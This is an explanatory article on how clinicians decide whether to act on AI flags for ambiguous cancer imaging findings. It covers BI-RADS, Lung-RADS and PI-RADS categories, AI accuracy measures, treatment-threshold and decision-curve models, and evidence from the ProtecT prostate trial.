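# Clinicians' acceptance of AI recommendations when cancer imaging is ambiguous

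## Ambiguous scans and the point at which AI gives its opinion

An indeterminate finding is an abnormality that clinicians cannot classify as benign or malignant from imaging alone. Such findings are common in cancer imaging, and clinicians have to decide whether to act on them or monitor them. Many radiology departments now also run artificial intelligence (AI) software on the images, so its output becomes part of that decision. Knowable Magazine reported that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology.

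In a hypothetical case, a scan shows a small lesion of a kind that turns out to be cancer 10% of the time, and the AI flags it. After studying the same images, the specialist thinks the lesion is probably benign and would rather scan the patient again in a few months than treat now. Following the AI would lead to unnecessary treatment if the lesion is benign, while waiting would delay treatment if it is cancer. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that radiologists should accept the AI's result every time it is right and dismiss it every time it is wrong, which she thought was hard but not hopeless.

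### How radiologists record doubt

Radiologists had ways of recording uncertainty long before AI arrived, mainly numbered scales that link a finding's appearance to a recommended next step. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes the scales for breast and lung and helped develop the one for prostate. All three have a middle range for findings that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly alarming.

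The scale for breast imaging is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 1 means a negative examination, 2 a benign finding, 3 "probably benign", and 4 and 5 increasing degrees of suspicion. One of the wordings for category 3 in ACR's *Mammography FAQ*, "Probably Benign — Short Interval Follow-up Suggested", combines the judgement with the advice. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, puts the risk of malignancy in this category at 0–2% and says repeat examinations are usually scheduled at 6, 12 and 24 months. The current edition of the manual, BI-RADS v2025, keeps the overall category structure, according to Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) in *BI-RADS v2025*.

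The 2% ceiling holds up fairly well in practice. Radiology Business reported an analysis of more than 3 million diagnostic mammograms, in which radiologists initially put 15.5% in category 3. Of the women in that category who then had a biopsy or at least 24 months of imaging follow-up, 0.91% had cancer. That figure excludes women who dropped out of follow-up, whose cancer rate is unknown.

An earlier study of the same national database examined when cancers were found among 45,202 women with category 3 lesions. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues found that more than half of the malignancies were detected within six months, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly (2020). This counts against some older research, described in RSNA's *Six-Month Follow-Up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography*, which had suggested that the first repeat could safely be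 delayed from six months to a year. Some doctors and patients also departed from the recommended wait with no AI involved. Of the 45,202 women, 1,574 had a biopsy at once, and 72 of those (4.6%) had cancer. Either the doctors and patients who skipped the wait had picked out the more worrying lesions, or some of those lesions should not have been placed in category 3.

Radiologists do not agree well on which breast lesions belong in BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign". The review *BI-RADS 3* describes the category as perhaps the hardest for breast imagers to use properly, and cites studies of mammography and of MRI that each found considerable disagreement between readers. So when an AI and a radiologist differ over such a lesion, two radiologists might well have differed over it too.

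Lung-RADS, the scale for lung screening with low-dose CT, has two ambiguous categories. In ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022), a solid nodule of 6 mm to just under 8 mm on a first scan is category 3, "probably benign", and the next step is another CT in six months. A solid nodule of 8 mm to just under 15 mm is category 4A, "suspicious", and the next step is a CT in three months, with the option of PET/CT (a scan that also picks up metabolic activity) if the solid part measures 8 mm or more. Heußel's *Lung-RADS* (2022) gives the probability of malignancy under the preceding version of the scale as 1–2% for category 3 and 5–15% for category 4A. The percentages in the 2022 table, 9% for category 3 and 4% for 4A, are the estimated shares of screened people who fall into each category, not probabilities of malignancy.

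ACR has since released Lung-RADS v2026. Radiologists using it report nodule sizes in whole millimetres and apply a new definition of growth that allows for measurement error between scans, according to UA.News' *US College of Radiology updates lung CT evaluation rules*. Such revisions can change a borderline nodule's category even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. AuntMinnie reported that a team led by Dexter Mendoza of Mount Sinai in New York has also warned that Lung-RADS may perform differently in everyday practice than in research settings, so the percentages above are best read as approximate.

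PI-RADS, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System, grades MRI findings from 1 to 5 by the likelihood of clinically significant cancer, roughly one that is large or aggressive enough to matter. Category 3 is the equivocal grade, and the scale assigns it no fixed probability. Published rates of clinically significant cancer in this category vary widely between hospitals, with many at about 10% to 20%. There is also no single prescribed next step. Urologists consider the man's level of PSA (a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer) relative to the size of his prostate, his family history and any earlier biopsies, and then either take a biopsy or continue monitoring him.

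The example lesion's 10% chance of cancer therefore leads to different advice in different organs. In the breast, 10% is far too high for category 3, so the lesion would go into category 4, for which radiologists recommend biopsy. The breast MRI studies that Minichetti and colleagues reviewed found cancer in 2.5% to 14.2% of lesions in 4A, the lowest subdivision of category 4. In the lung, 10% is in the middle of the range for Lung-RADS 4A, and the usual advice is to scan again in three months. In the prostate, it is within the range for PI-RADS 3, where either biopsy or follow-up is an option. Part of the difference arises because a needle biopsy is riskier in the lung than in the breast. Whatever the probability of cancer, deciding what to do requires weighing the harm of acting against the harm of waiting. The same comparison determines the treatment threshold, which is the probability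 at which treating and waiting have equal expected value.

### From a repeat scan to treatment

These recommendations have four levels of increasing intensity. The lowest is routine follow-up, in which the person returns at the normal screening interval, which is twelve months for Lung-RADS 1 and 2. The second is an early repeat scan after three or six months. The third is biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine. The highest is treatment, usually surgery, radiotherapy or drugs.

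Follow-up can lower a patient's risk category as well as raise it. If a category 3 breast lesion stays stable for 24 months, the radiologist reclassifies it as category 2, benign. If it changes, the patient should have a prompt biopsy because the risk of cancer is higher. *Clinical significance of interval changes in breast lesions*, a study of breast ultrasound, compiles published malignancy rates of 10% to 56% for probably benign lesions that changed on follow-up mammography and 0% to 33% for those that changed on ultrasound, compared with under 2% for the category as a whole. An early repeat scan therefore helps distinguish cancers from benign lesions by showing whether they change over time.

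How much time to allow is less certain. HealthDay's *Small Pulmonary Nodules May Warrant Closer Monitoring Than Currently Recommended* (2026) describes a trial by Michael Gould and colleagues that compared less and more intensive follow-up in 34,686 patients with a new lung nodule of 15 mm or less, across 24 clusters of US hospitals and health systems. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer within 27 months in 1.5% of the less intensive group and 1.4% of the more intensive group. Among patients with cancer and a recorded tumour size, 36.3% of the less intensive group had tumours larger than 20 mm at diagnosis, compared with 27.7% of the more intensive group. The trial did not show that the less intensive schedule was worse, but it could not rule out a difference larger than the margin the investigators had agreed to accept.

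Watchful waiting, in the broad sense, is any plan that defers treatment and monitors the finding. Active surveillance is the version with scheduled tests and set triggers for treatment. Either can come before or after a biopsy, since some patients with a proven low-risk cancer also choose to wait. Biopsy normally comes between suspicion and treatment, but surgeons sometimes remove a suspicious lung nodule or kidney mass without sampling it first. An AI flag on the image then matters more than it would if a pathologist were still going to examine tissue before the operation.

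*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes most AI models in the field as tools that help radiologists detect lesions, measure them or make decisions. In screening, the usual output is a suggestion to recall the person for further tests, not a diagnosis or a treatment.

People decide on treatment, usually several of them together. For biopsy-proven breast cancer, ACR (2025) changed the recommended management from surgical excision to follow-up with a surgeon or oncologist and definitive local therapy, "usually surgery". The new manual leaves the timing and type of that therapy to the multidisciplinary team (Minichetti et al.). For the example lesion, the software has reported suspicion and someone must work out what that suspicion justifies, so the specialist is rarely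 refusing an instruction to treat.

### What the AI produces, and how often it is right

AI output comes in a few forms, and one product often combines several. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a typical system on mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. The system scored each examination from 0 to 100, marked the suspicious region on the image if the score was 10 or more, and used a cut-off of 40 to decide whether to flag the examination. People choose this cut-off, which is called the operating point. Earlier work had set it at 40 so that the AI would clear healthy women about as often as the average screening radiologist does. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms.

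A flag alone doesn't show how close the case was to the threshold. In that study, scores of 41 and 99 would both have produced one. Kottler argued in the Knowable Magazine interview that AI tools should therefore report a confidence estimate with each result, because no radiologist can know the quirks of every system in use. Some newer programs also draft all or part of the written report. A draft can include a recommendation in ordinary words, such as a repeat scan in six months, which makes it look much like a colleague's advice.

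To judge these outputs, a clinician needs to know how often they are right, which can be measured in several ways. The Karolinska sample had 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years of the mammogram. With no radiologist involved, the AI's flags were distributed as follows.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 261 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 276 |
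| AI did not flag | 118 (false negatives) | 364 (true negatives) | 482 |
| Total | 379 | 379 | 758 |

A false positive is a flag on a woman without cancer, and a false negative is a cancer that the AI doesn't flag. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the AI flags (261 of 379, or 69%). Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it leaves unflagged (364 of 379, or 96%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged women who have cancer (261 of 276, or 95%).

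The 118 false negatives include cancers that surfaced up to two years after the mammogram, and some of these may not have been visible to a person or to software when the mammogram was taken. The PPV of 95% is high largely because the researchers built the sample with one cancer for every healthy woman. In ordinary screening, well under one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the same AI with the same cut-off would have a far lower PPV.

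Sensitivity and specificity can be measured for clinicians as well as for AI. In the example, the AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. The specialist calls 30% of cancers and 75% of benign lesions "probably benign", which gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%. The specialist who disagrees with the AI's flag has therefore been somewhat less accurate than the AI on both measures, but that alone does not determine who is right about this lesion.

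### Where the output enters the reading

Clinicians can see an AI's flag at different points in reading a scan. In concurrent reading, the AI's score and marks are on the screen while the radiologist looks at the images. In a second-reader arrangement, the radiologist forms a view before opening the AI's result. Many European breast screening programmes use "second reader" differently. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and the AI can replace one of them. Its flag then counts as one reader's opinion, and the remaining radiologist may give theirs without having seen it.

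In triage, the AI sorts examinations before anyone reads them, for instance into low-risk and high-risk piles. The radiologist may not see an explicit opinion on a given scan, but still knows, or comes to sense, that the high-risk pile holds more cancers than usual. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that this can shift the radiologist's operating point without the radiologist noticing.

The last point at which AI can give its opinion is arbitration, when a further reader or a panel reviews cases on which readers disagree or, in some centres, every proposed recall. At Karolinska, if either of two radiologists flags an examination, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman. In the hospital's original screening of the 758 women, done without AI, radiologists flagged 258 and, after discussion, recalled 238. The PPV rose from 93% of the flagged to 97% of the recalled,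 but 9 of the 20 women who were flagged and not recalled had cancer. In the later reader study, the panel could see the AI's score and marks during these discussions, so the software could affect a case both at the first reading and at the decision on recall.

In that study, the AI also appeared to change the radiologists' decisions almost entirely in cases where they were already unsure. They read all the mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it, and graded each on a five-step scale like BI-RADS. Among examinations they had first flagged and graded 3, the first reader withdrew the flag in 64 of 215 with AI, and the second reader in 97 of 201. In grades 4 and 5, neither reader withdrew more than five. Some of these changes may not be due to the AI, because nobody read the set twice without it, and radiologists who grade a doubtful mammogram a second time sometimes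 change their minds unprompted.

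## How likely cancer must be before treatment beats waiting

Two doctors can agree that a lesion has a 10% chance of being cancer and still disagree about treating it, because one worries more about missing a cancer and the other about an unnecessary operation. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula that weighs these harms to calculate a treatment threshold, the probability of cancer above which treating is better than waiting. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues rank it among the most important advances in medical decision-making, but acknowledge that few clinicians use it at the bedside.

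### Four outcomes and one ratio

The patient either has cancer or does not, and the clinician either treats now or waits. Pauker and Kassirer gave each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the patient.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now | U1 | U2 |
| Wait | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treatment, B, is U1 − U3, or how much better off a patient with cancer is for having treatment now. The harm, H, is U4 − U2, or how much worse off a patient without cancer is for having had it. If p is the probability of cancer, treating has an expected value of p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2, and waiting has an expected value of p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. Subtracting one from the other shows that treating is better when

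p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when p = H / (B + H), or 1 / (1 + B/H). Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units.

For the example lesion the ratio is 4, so the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Suppose a surgeon treated 100 patients with such lesions and 10 of them had cancer. Those 10 would gain 4 units each and the other 90 would lose 1 unit each, for a net loss of 50. If 20 of the 100 had cancer, the gain of 80 would equal the loss of 80. So before the AI or the specialist has given an opinion, waiting is better than treating for a lesion with a 10% chance of cancer. Even at the 20% threshold, four out of five treated patients do not have cancer.

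| B/H | Treatment threshold | Better choice at a 10% chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Wait |
| 4 | 20% | Wait |
| 10 | 9.1% | Treat, by a narrow margin |
| 30 | 3.2% | Treat |

As the benefit-to-harm ratio rises, the threshold drops quickly and then levels off. Raising the ratio from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold by 30 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 30 lowers it by fewer than six. For a lesion with a 10% chance of being cancer, treatment beats waiting only if the ratio is above 9. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, cite an estimated ratio of about 36 for treating suspected tuberculosis, which corresponds to a threshold under 3%. Ratios that high are less plausible for most cancer treatment, because an unneeded operation usually harms a patient more than an unneeded course of antibiotics.

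B is the value of treating now instead of after a period of follow-up, not the value of curing the cancer. If a repeat scan in three months would catch the cancer while surgeons can still cure it, B is small and the threshold is high, however dangerous the cancer would be if left untreated. Realistic values for B and H have to come from trials of early and deferred treatment. A doctor's fear of being sued can also shift the weights.

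A specialist who decides not to act on an AI flag may therefore still agree with the software's estimate. If both put the chance of cancer at 15%, a specialist whose threshold for treatment is 20% will wait, while software with a lower operating point will flag the lesion. Whoever set that operating point also decided, knowingly or not, how many false alarms to accept for each cancer detected.

### Biopsy as a third option

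Clinicians can often take a sample before treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test to the model and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The clinician should leave the patient untreated below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and between them test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

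*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for the expected value of each option. With the value of waiting set at zero, the formulas reduce to the following.

- Treat now: p × B − (1 − p) × H
- Biopsy, and treat if it is positive: p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − h

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the biopsy, and h is the harm it does to every patient who has it. The two thresholds are the probabilities of cancer at which the biopsy's value equals zero and at which it equals the value of treating.

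- Testing threshold: [(1 − Sp) × H + h] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]
- Test-treatment threshold: [Sp × H − h] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

For the example lesion, H is 1 and B is 4. Suppose a biopsy has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a harm of 0.05, a twentieth of the harm of unneeded treatment. Treating is then worth 5p − 1 and biopsy is worth 3.62p − 0.07. Biopsy is better than waiting when p is above 0.07/3.62, or about 2%, and treating without a biopsy is better than biopsy when p is above 0.93/1.38, or about 67%. At a 10% chance of cancer, waiting is worth 0, treating −0.5 and biopsy 0.29, so biopsy is best.

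This makes a specialist's disagreement with an AI much less important. The AI's flag or the specialist's doubt may change the estimated probability of cancer, but the best next step is the same as long as that probability stays between 2% and 67%. The 20% threshold determines the choice between treatment and waiting only when biopsy is impossible or too dangerous, or when the surgeon plans to operate without one.

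The more harmful a biopsy is, the narrower the range of cancer probabilities over which it is worth doing. If its harm were 0.5, half that of unneeded treatment, biopsy would be the best option only between about 14% and 35%. At a harm of about 0.7, the range shrinks to a single point at 20%, and the choice is again between treating and waiting. For the example lesion, biopsy is better than waiting as long as the biopsy's harm is below 0.34.

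The derivation also assumes that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity. That is reasonable for a pathologist's yes or no, but less so for software that scores an image from 0 to 100. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off for such a test changes with the patient's starting probability, and that ignoring this biases the model towards too little testing. A clinician who can move the cut-off could require a higher score before acting on a low-risk patient and a lower one for a high-risk patient, so the test would be worth using in more people than if the cut-off were fixed.

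### The published bands for lung nodules

Chest physicians already use probability bands like these to manage lung nodules. *Comparison of four models predicting the malignancy of pulmonary nodules*, a study at one Korean hospital, describes the bands used by the American College of Chest Physicians (ACCP) and the British Thoracic Society (BTS).

| | Watch | Investigate further | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
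| Example values | Below 2% | 2–67% | Above 67% |
| ACCP | Below 5% | 5–65% | Above 65% |
| BTS | Below 10% | 10–70% | Above 70% |

The upper limits agree closely, though partly by luck, since the example's values are invented. Guideline Central's *Evaluation Of Individuals With Pulmonary Nodules* lists the ACCP's advice to go to surgery above 65%, which applies to solid nodules larger than 8 mm, as grade 2C, a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The guideline table in *Pulmonary nodules*, a 2026 review, still includes the ACCP's bands.

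The lower limits are further apart, and the one in Lung-RADS is higher still. In an early version of that scale, reproduced in *Surveillance of the Remaining Nodules after Resection of the Dominant Lung Adenocarcinoma*, doctors consider taking tissue only when the chance of cancer is above 15%. If only the biopsy changed, its harm would have to be about 0.52 to raise the example's testing threshold to 15%. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest checking whether such a number is sensible by asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect version of the test to find one cancer. With a benefit of 4, a harm of 0.05 works out at 80 biopsies per cancer, and a harm of 0.52 at about eight.

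*Navigating pulmonary nodules*, a 2026 review for primary care doctors, estimates that about 1.6 million lung nodules are discovered in Americans each year and that about 5% are malignant. A 2% testing threshold would send the average nodule for biopsy. Part of the gap is therefore that lung biopsy does more harm than the example assumes. The rest is probably because the three-option model leaves out repeat CT scans. A repeat scan is itself a cheap and nearly harmless test, so waiting with a scan booked is worth more than waiting and learning nothing.

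Practice is closer to the example for breast lesions, where a needle biopsy is safer. Radiologists switch from follow-up to biopsy when the likelihood of cancer reaches about 2%, the upper limit of BI-RADS category 3.

*Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* reports that lung guidelines still use different thresholds, and *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* describes a further disagreement over when predicted risk should enter the decision at all. Even a well-chosen threshold is little help to a clinician if the predicted risk is wrong. Korean researchers applied four published risk calculators to 242 nodules with a confirmed diagnosis. Under the ACCP limits, between 64% and 94% of the nodules fell in the middle risk band, depending on the calculator. The Brock model put 29 nodules below the BTS's 10% limit, where doctors would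 only monitor them, but 16 of those 29 were cancers. Nodules with a confirmed diagnosis are probably more suspicious than nodules in general, which would make any calculator appear to underestimate risk.

### Net benefit: the same trade-off for a whole population

A hospital that is choosing software wants to know how a policy would work out across all its patients. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), starting from the idea that a person's threshold reveals how they weigh the two kinds of error. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The measure, net benefit,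 applies that exchange rate to everyone:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt / (1 − pt)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and pt is the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, pt / (1 − pt) is 0.25, so four false positives cancel out one true positive.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 lesions like the example, 100 of them cancers, and cannot biopsy them. It could treat every lesion the AI flags, or every lesion except those the specialist calls probably benign.

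| Policy | Cancers treated | Benign lesions treated | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Follow the specialist | 70 | 225 | 0.014 |
| Follow the AI | 80 | 135 | 0.046 |

A net benefit of 0.046 is equivalent to treating 46 cancers per 1,000 patients and no benign lesions. Treating whenever the specialist suspects cancer is only slightly better than treating nobody, and at a threshold of 25% it would be worse. These figures compare policies of always following one opinion, so they do not show how to manage a lesion when the hospital has both opinions.

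In their 2008 paper, Vickers and his colleagues applied the measure to 740 men with raised PSA, 192 of whom had cancer on biopsy. They built a statistical model from the men's age, two PSA measurements and a rectal examination. At a threshold of 25%, using the model to decide whom to biopsy had a net benefit of 0.117. The same formula gives 0.013 for biopsying all the men. At 15% the gap is much narrower, 0.159 against 0.129, because someone who is very worried about missing a cancer gains little from a model that spares people biopsies. The researchers fitted and scored the model on the same men, which tends to overstate its performance, though their simulations suggest the effect was small with a sample this large.

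Net benefit also detects inaccurate risk estimates, which the usual accuracy measures miss. Researchers often summarise an AI's accuracy by how well it ranks cancers above benign cases. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking intact, yet a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and turn down a biopsy. Developers of newer tools also use net benefit. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 study of software that classifies breast cell samples, reports the model's net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times.

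### Counting the same outcome twice

Pauker and Kassirer's formula works only if the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that they often are not, because doctors define some diseases by the events that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people who had already had a blood clot. Another clot occurred in 7.1% of the placebo group and 1.3% of the treated group, a relative reduction of about 81%, and they put the harm from bleeding at 4.8%. Using "another clot" as both the disease and the outcome gives a treatment threshold of 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%. No doctor waits for that much certainty, and the calculation in effect counts the 7.1% risk twice. Everyone in the trial already had the disease, in the sense of a tendency to clot. The threshold should instead be the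 risk of another clot that justifies the drug, which is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%.

The original formula normally holds for an indeterminate finding, because a pathologist identifies cancer from tissue and not from what later happens to the patient. But overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient, can lead to the same mistake. Suppose half the cancers among the example lesions are harmless, so the chance of a harmful cancer is 5%. The 20% threshold used an average benefit of 4 across all cancers, including harmless ones. Treating a harmless cancer does 1 unit of harm, so treating a harmful one must gain 9 units to bring the average to 4. The threshold for harmful cancer is therefore 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Comparing 5% with this threshold leads to the same choice as comparing the 10% chance of any cancer with 20%. Overdiagnosis is counted twice if 5% is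 compared with 20%, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also account for the patient's preferences. They multiply the harm of treatment by how bad the patient considers it relative to the harm of the disease, a ratio that equals 1 when the patient minds both equally. In the research they cite, most patients rated a serious bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the 5.9% threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

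How much a patient minds the harm of treatment also has a large effect on the threshold for the example lesion. If treatment does the same harm to everyone who has it, the benefit of 4 is a gross benefit of 5 less a harm of 1, and the threshold is the harm divided by the gross benefit, or 20%. The threshold falls to 10% for a patient who minds the harm half as much, which makes treating and waiting equally good for this lesion, and rises to 40% for a patient who minds it twice as much. The ACCP's lung guideline allows for such differences, since a fully informed patient's wish for a definitive answer is enough by itself to justify surgical diagnosis.

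### Regret, and what physicians do

The threshold model rests on expected utility theory, in which a rational person picks the option with the best average result. People routinely depart from this theory, and some researchers have rebuilt the model around regret. They define B as the regret a doctor expects to feel after failing to treat someone who had the disease, and H as the regret after treating someone who did not. The formula is still 1 / (1 + B/H), and the doctor rates each regret on a sliding scale. A specialist who still thinks about a missed cancer might put the ratio at 10 instead of 4, and would then treat once the probability of cancer reached 9%.

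Tsalatsanis and colleagues go further and mix the two approaches, on the theory that people decide partly by calculation and partly by intuition. Their threshold is

p × [1 + γ / (2 × (1 − γ)) × (Hr / H) × (1 − Br / Hr)]

where p is the ordinary threshold, Br and Hr are the two regrets, and γ is the weight of intuition, from 0 to 1. If the specialist with the regret ratio of 10 gives intuition a weight of only 0.1, and feels Hr to be as large as H, the example's threshold falls from 20% to 10%. At a weight of about 0.18 it reaches zero, and the specialist would treat everybody. This happens because the intuitive half of the model takes no account of probability, so the dread of missing a cancer is just as strong when the chance of one is 1% as when it is 50%. That may well describe how a frightened person decides, but it would make a poor rule for deciding.

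In their case study of a 66-year-old man with a raised PSA, the thresholds depend heavily on which harms the doctor counts. When only deaths count, they calculate that expected utility favours biopsy at the slightest suspicion of cancer and surgery when its probability is above 21%, which they say no physician or patient would accept. When they replace deaths from surgery with erectile dysfunction, which affects 37% of patients, the biopsy threshold rises to 21%. They report a surgery threshold of 49%, but the standard formula gives about 96% with the same inputs. Even the corrected calculation equates losing erectile function with dying, which few men would do. The implausible thresholds therefore result at least as much from crude values for B and H as from any failure of expected utility.

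There is little evidence on what physicians do in practice. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) surveyed 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians, about six invented cases of suspected lung clots or leukaemia that might relapse. The cases differed in the benefit and harm of treatment, but the probability of a clot was always 50%.

| Treatment's benefit relative to harm | Would treat for a lung clot | Would treat the leukaemia |
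|---|---|---|
| High | 41 of 41 | 36 of 41 |
| Intermediate | 40 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| Low | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |

The physicians' choices shifted in the direction the model predicts, but not by the amount it predicts. Treatment must have been the better option by expected utility in all six cases, because the number of physicians whose choice agreed with expected utility always equals the number who chose to treat. Yet most declined treatment when the benefit was low, even though the researchers had explained the rule for treating before the first case. Across all the answers, expected utility matched 68% of decisions, regret 76% and the mixed model 85%. The last two had an advantage because the researchers calculated them from each participant's own stated regrets. For the high-benefit lung clot, however, the mixed model matched only 30 of 41 decisions, while expected utility matched all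 41.

A person's threshold can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate students, most of them qualified doctors, to list the harms of wrongly treating and wrongly not treating a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The students then divided 100 points among the harms. The share given to wrong treatment is the threshold, H / (B + H). One class of 19 arrived at 51%, but when the researchers described patients to the same class and asked whom they would treat, the threshold was 36%. A 51% threshold implies that failing to treat a patient who needs it is about as bad as treating one who does not, while a 36% threshold implies that it is nearly twice as bad.

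## What trials show about waiting and treating

The threshold formula uses one value for the benefit of treating a cancer now instead of later, and another for the harm of treating someone who has no cancer. The best evidence on the benefit of earlier treatment comes from trials that compared treatment with monitoring and followed patients for years. In the main trials, biopsies had already confirmed the patients' diagnoses, so the results show how delay affects people who have cancer but don't help clinicians interpret an unclear scan.

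### Fifteen years of follow-up in prostate cancer

Between 1999 and 2009, investigators in the British ProtecT trial gave 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 a PSA test. They diagnosed 2,664 of them with localised prostate cancer, which has not visibly spread beyond the prostate. Of these, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy with a few months of hormone treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the outcomes after a median of 15 years, with complete follow-up for 98% of the assigned men.

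Doctors measured the monitored men's PSA every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. If a man's PSA rose by at least 50% within a year, or if he or his doctor was worried, they reviewed whether to continue monitoring. This is a form of active surveillance, though looser than most current programmes.

| Outcome | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
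|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Death from any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Metastases | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Long-term hormone treatment | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |
| Clinical progression | 141 (25.9%) | 58 (10.5%) | 60 (11.0%) |

Early treatment roughly halved the number of men whose cancer spread, but it had no clear effect on how many died. The whole trial recorded only 45 deaths from prostate cancer, so the estimates are imprecise. The figures for surgery are compatible with anything from a death rate 69% lower than under monitoring to one 39% higher. A difference in deaths may still emerge, since some men lived for 10 to 20 years after their metastases appeared.

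Metastases at ten years poorly predicted deaths from prostate cancer by fifteen years. Of the 22 monitored men who had metastases at ten years, 3 had died of prostate cancer five years later, compared with 2 of 8 in the surgery group and 7 of 10 in the radiotherapy group. Hamdy and colleagues think newer drugs prolonged many of these men's lives. They also question whether metastasis can substitute for death as an outcome in studies of cancers found this early.

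The harms of treatment were much more common than deaths from the disease. Between 7 and 12 years after joining, 18% to 24% of men in the surgery group needed pads for urinary leakage, compared with 9% to 11% in the monitoring group and 3% to 8% in the radiotherapy group. In an earlier report on the same men, summarised in The ASCO Post's *Patient-Reported Outcomes After Active Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy*, surgery had the worst effects on sexual function and continence, and radiotherapy had the worst effects on the bowel. General quality of life was similar in all three groups from year 7 to year 12. Many men therefore either adapted to these problems or had them mildly.

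### Turning the results into a threshold

To apply the threshold formula to these numbers, suppose a doctor cares only about metastases and lasting leakage. Compared with monitoring, surgery lowered the rate of metastases by 4.7 percentage points and raised the rate of leakage by about 11. If one metastasis is as bad as m cases of leakage, the net benefit of early surgery is 0.047 × m − 0.11 for a man with cancer, and the harm to a man without cancer is at least 0.11. The treatment threshold is then 0.11 / (0.047 × m).

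The threshold is 47% if a doctor sets m at 5, 23% at 10, and 12% at 20. The example lesion's threshold of 20% corresponds to an m of about 12.

The calculation is rough, and surgeons do not remove a prostate because of a scan alone. The calculation probably understates the harm to a man without cancer, because many of the monitored men later had surgery, which caused some of their leakage. Counting the loss of sexual function would raise the threshold, and any real reduction in deaths would lower it.

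### What happened to the men who waited

Most of the men who started with monitoring were later treated. About 30% had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, 55% within ten and 61% by the end of follow-up. Hamdy and colleagues write that doctors and patients often made the early switches without evidence of progression, probably out of anxiety. At the last count, 133 of the 545 men (24%) were alive and had never had treatment for their cancer.

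This makes the comparison closer to "treat now or perhaps later" than to "treat or don't treat", which suits the threshold formula. Some men also declined their assigned option. Of the 553 men assigned to surgery, 95 began with monitoring instead. Both kinds of switching make the groups' treatment more alike, which tends to shrink the differences in their outcomes.

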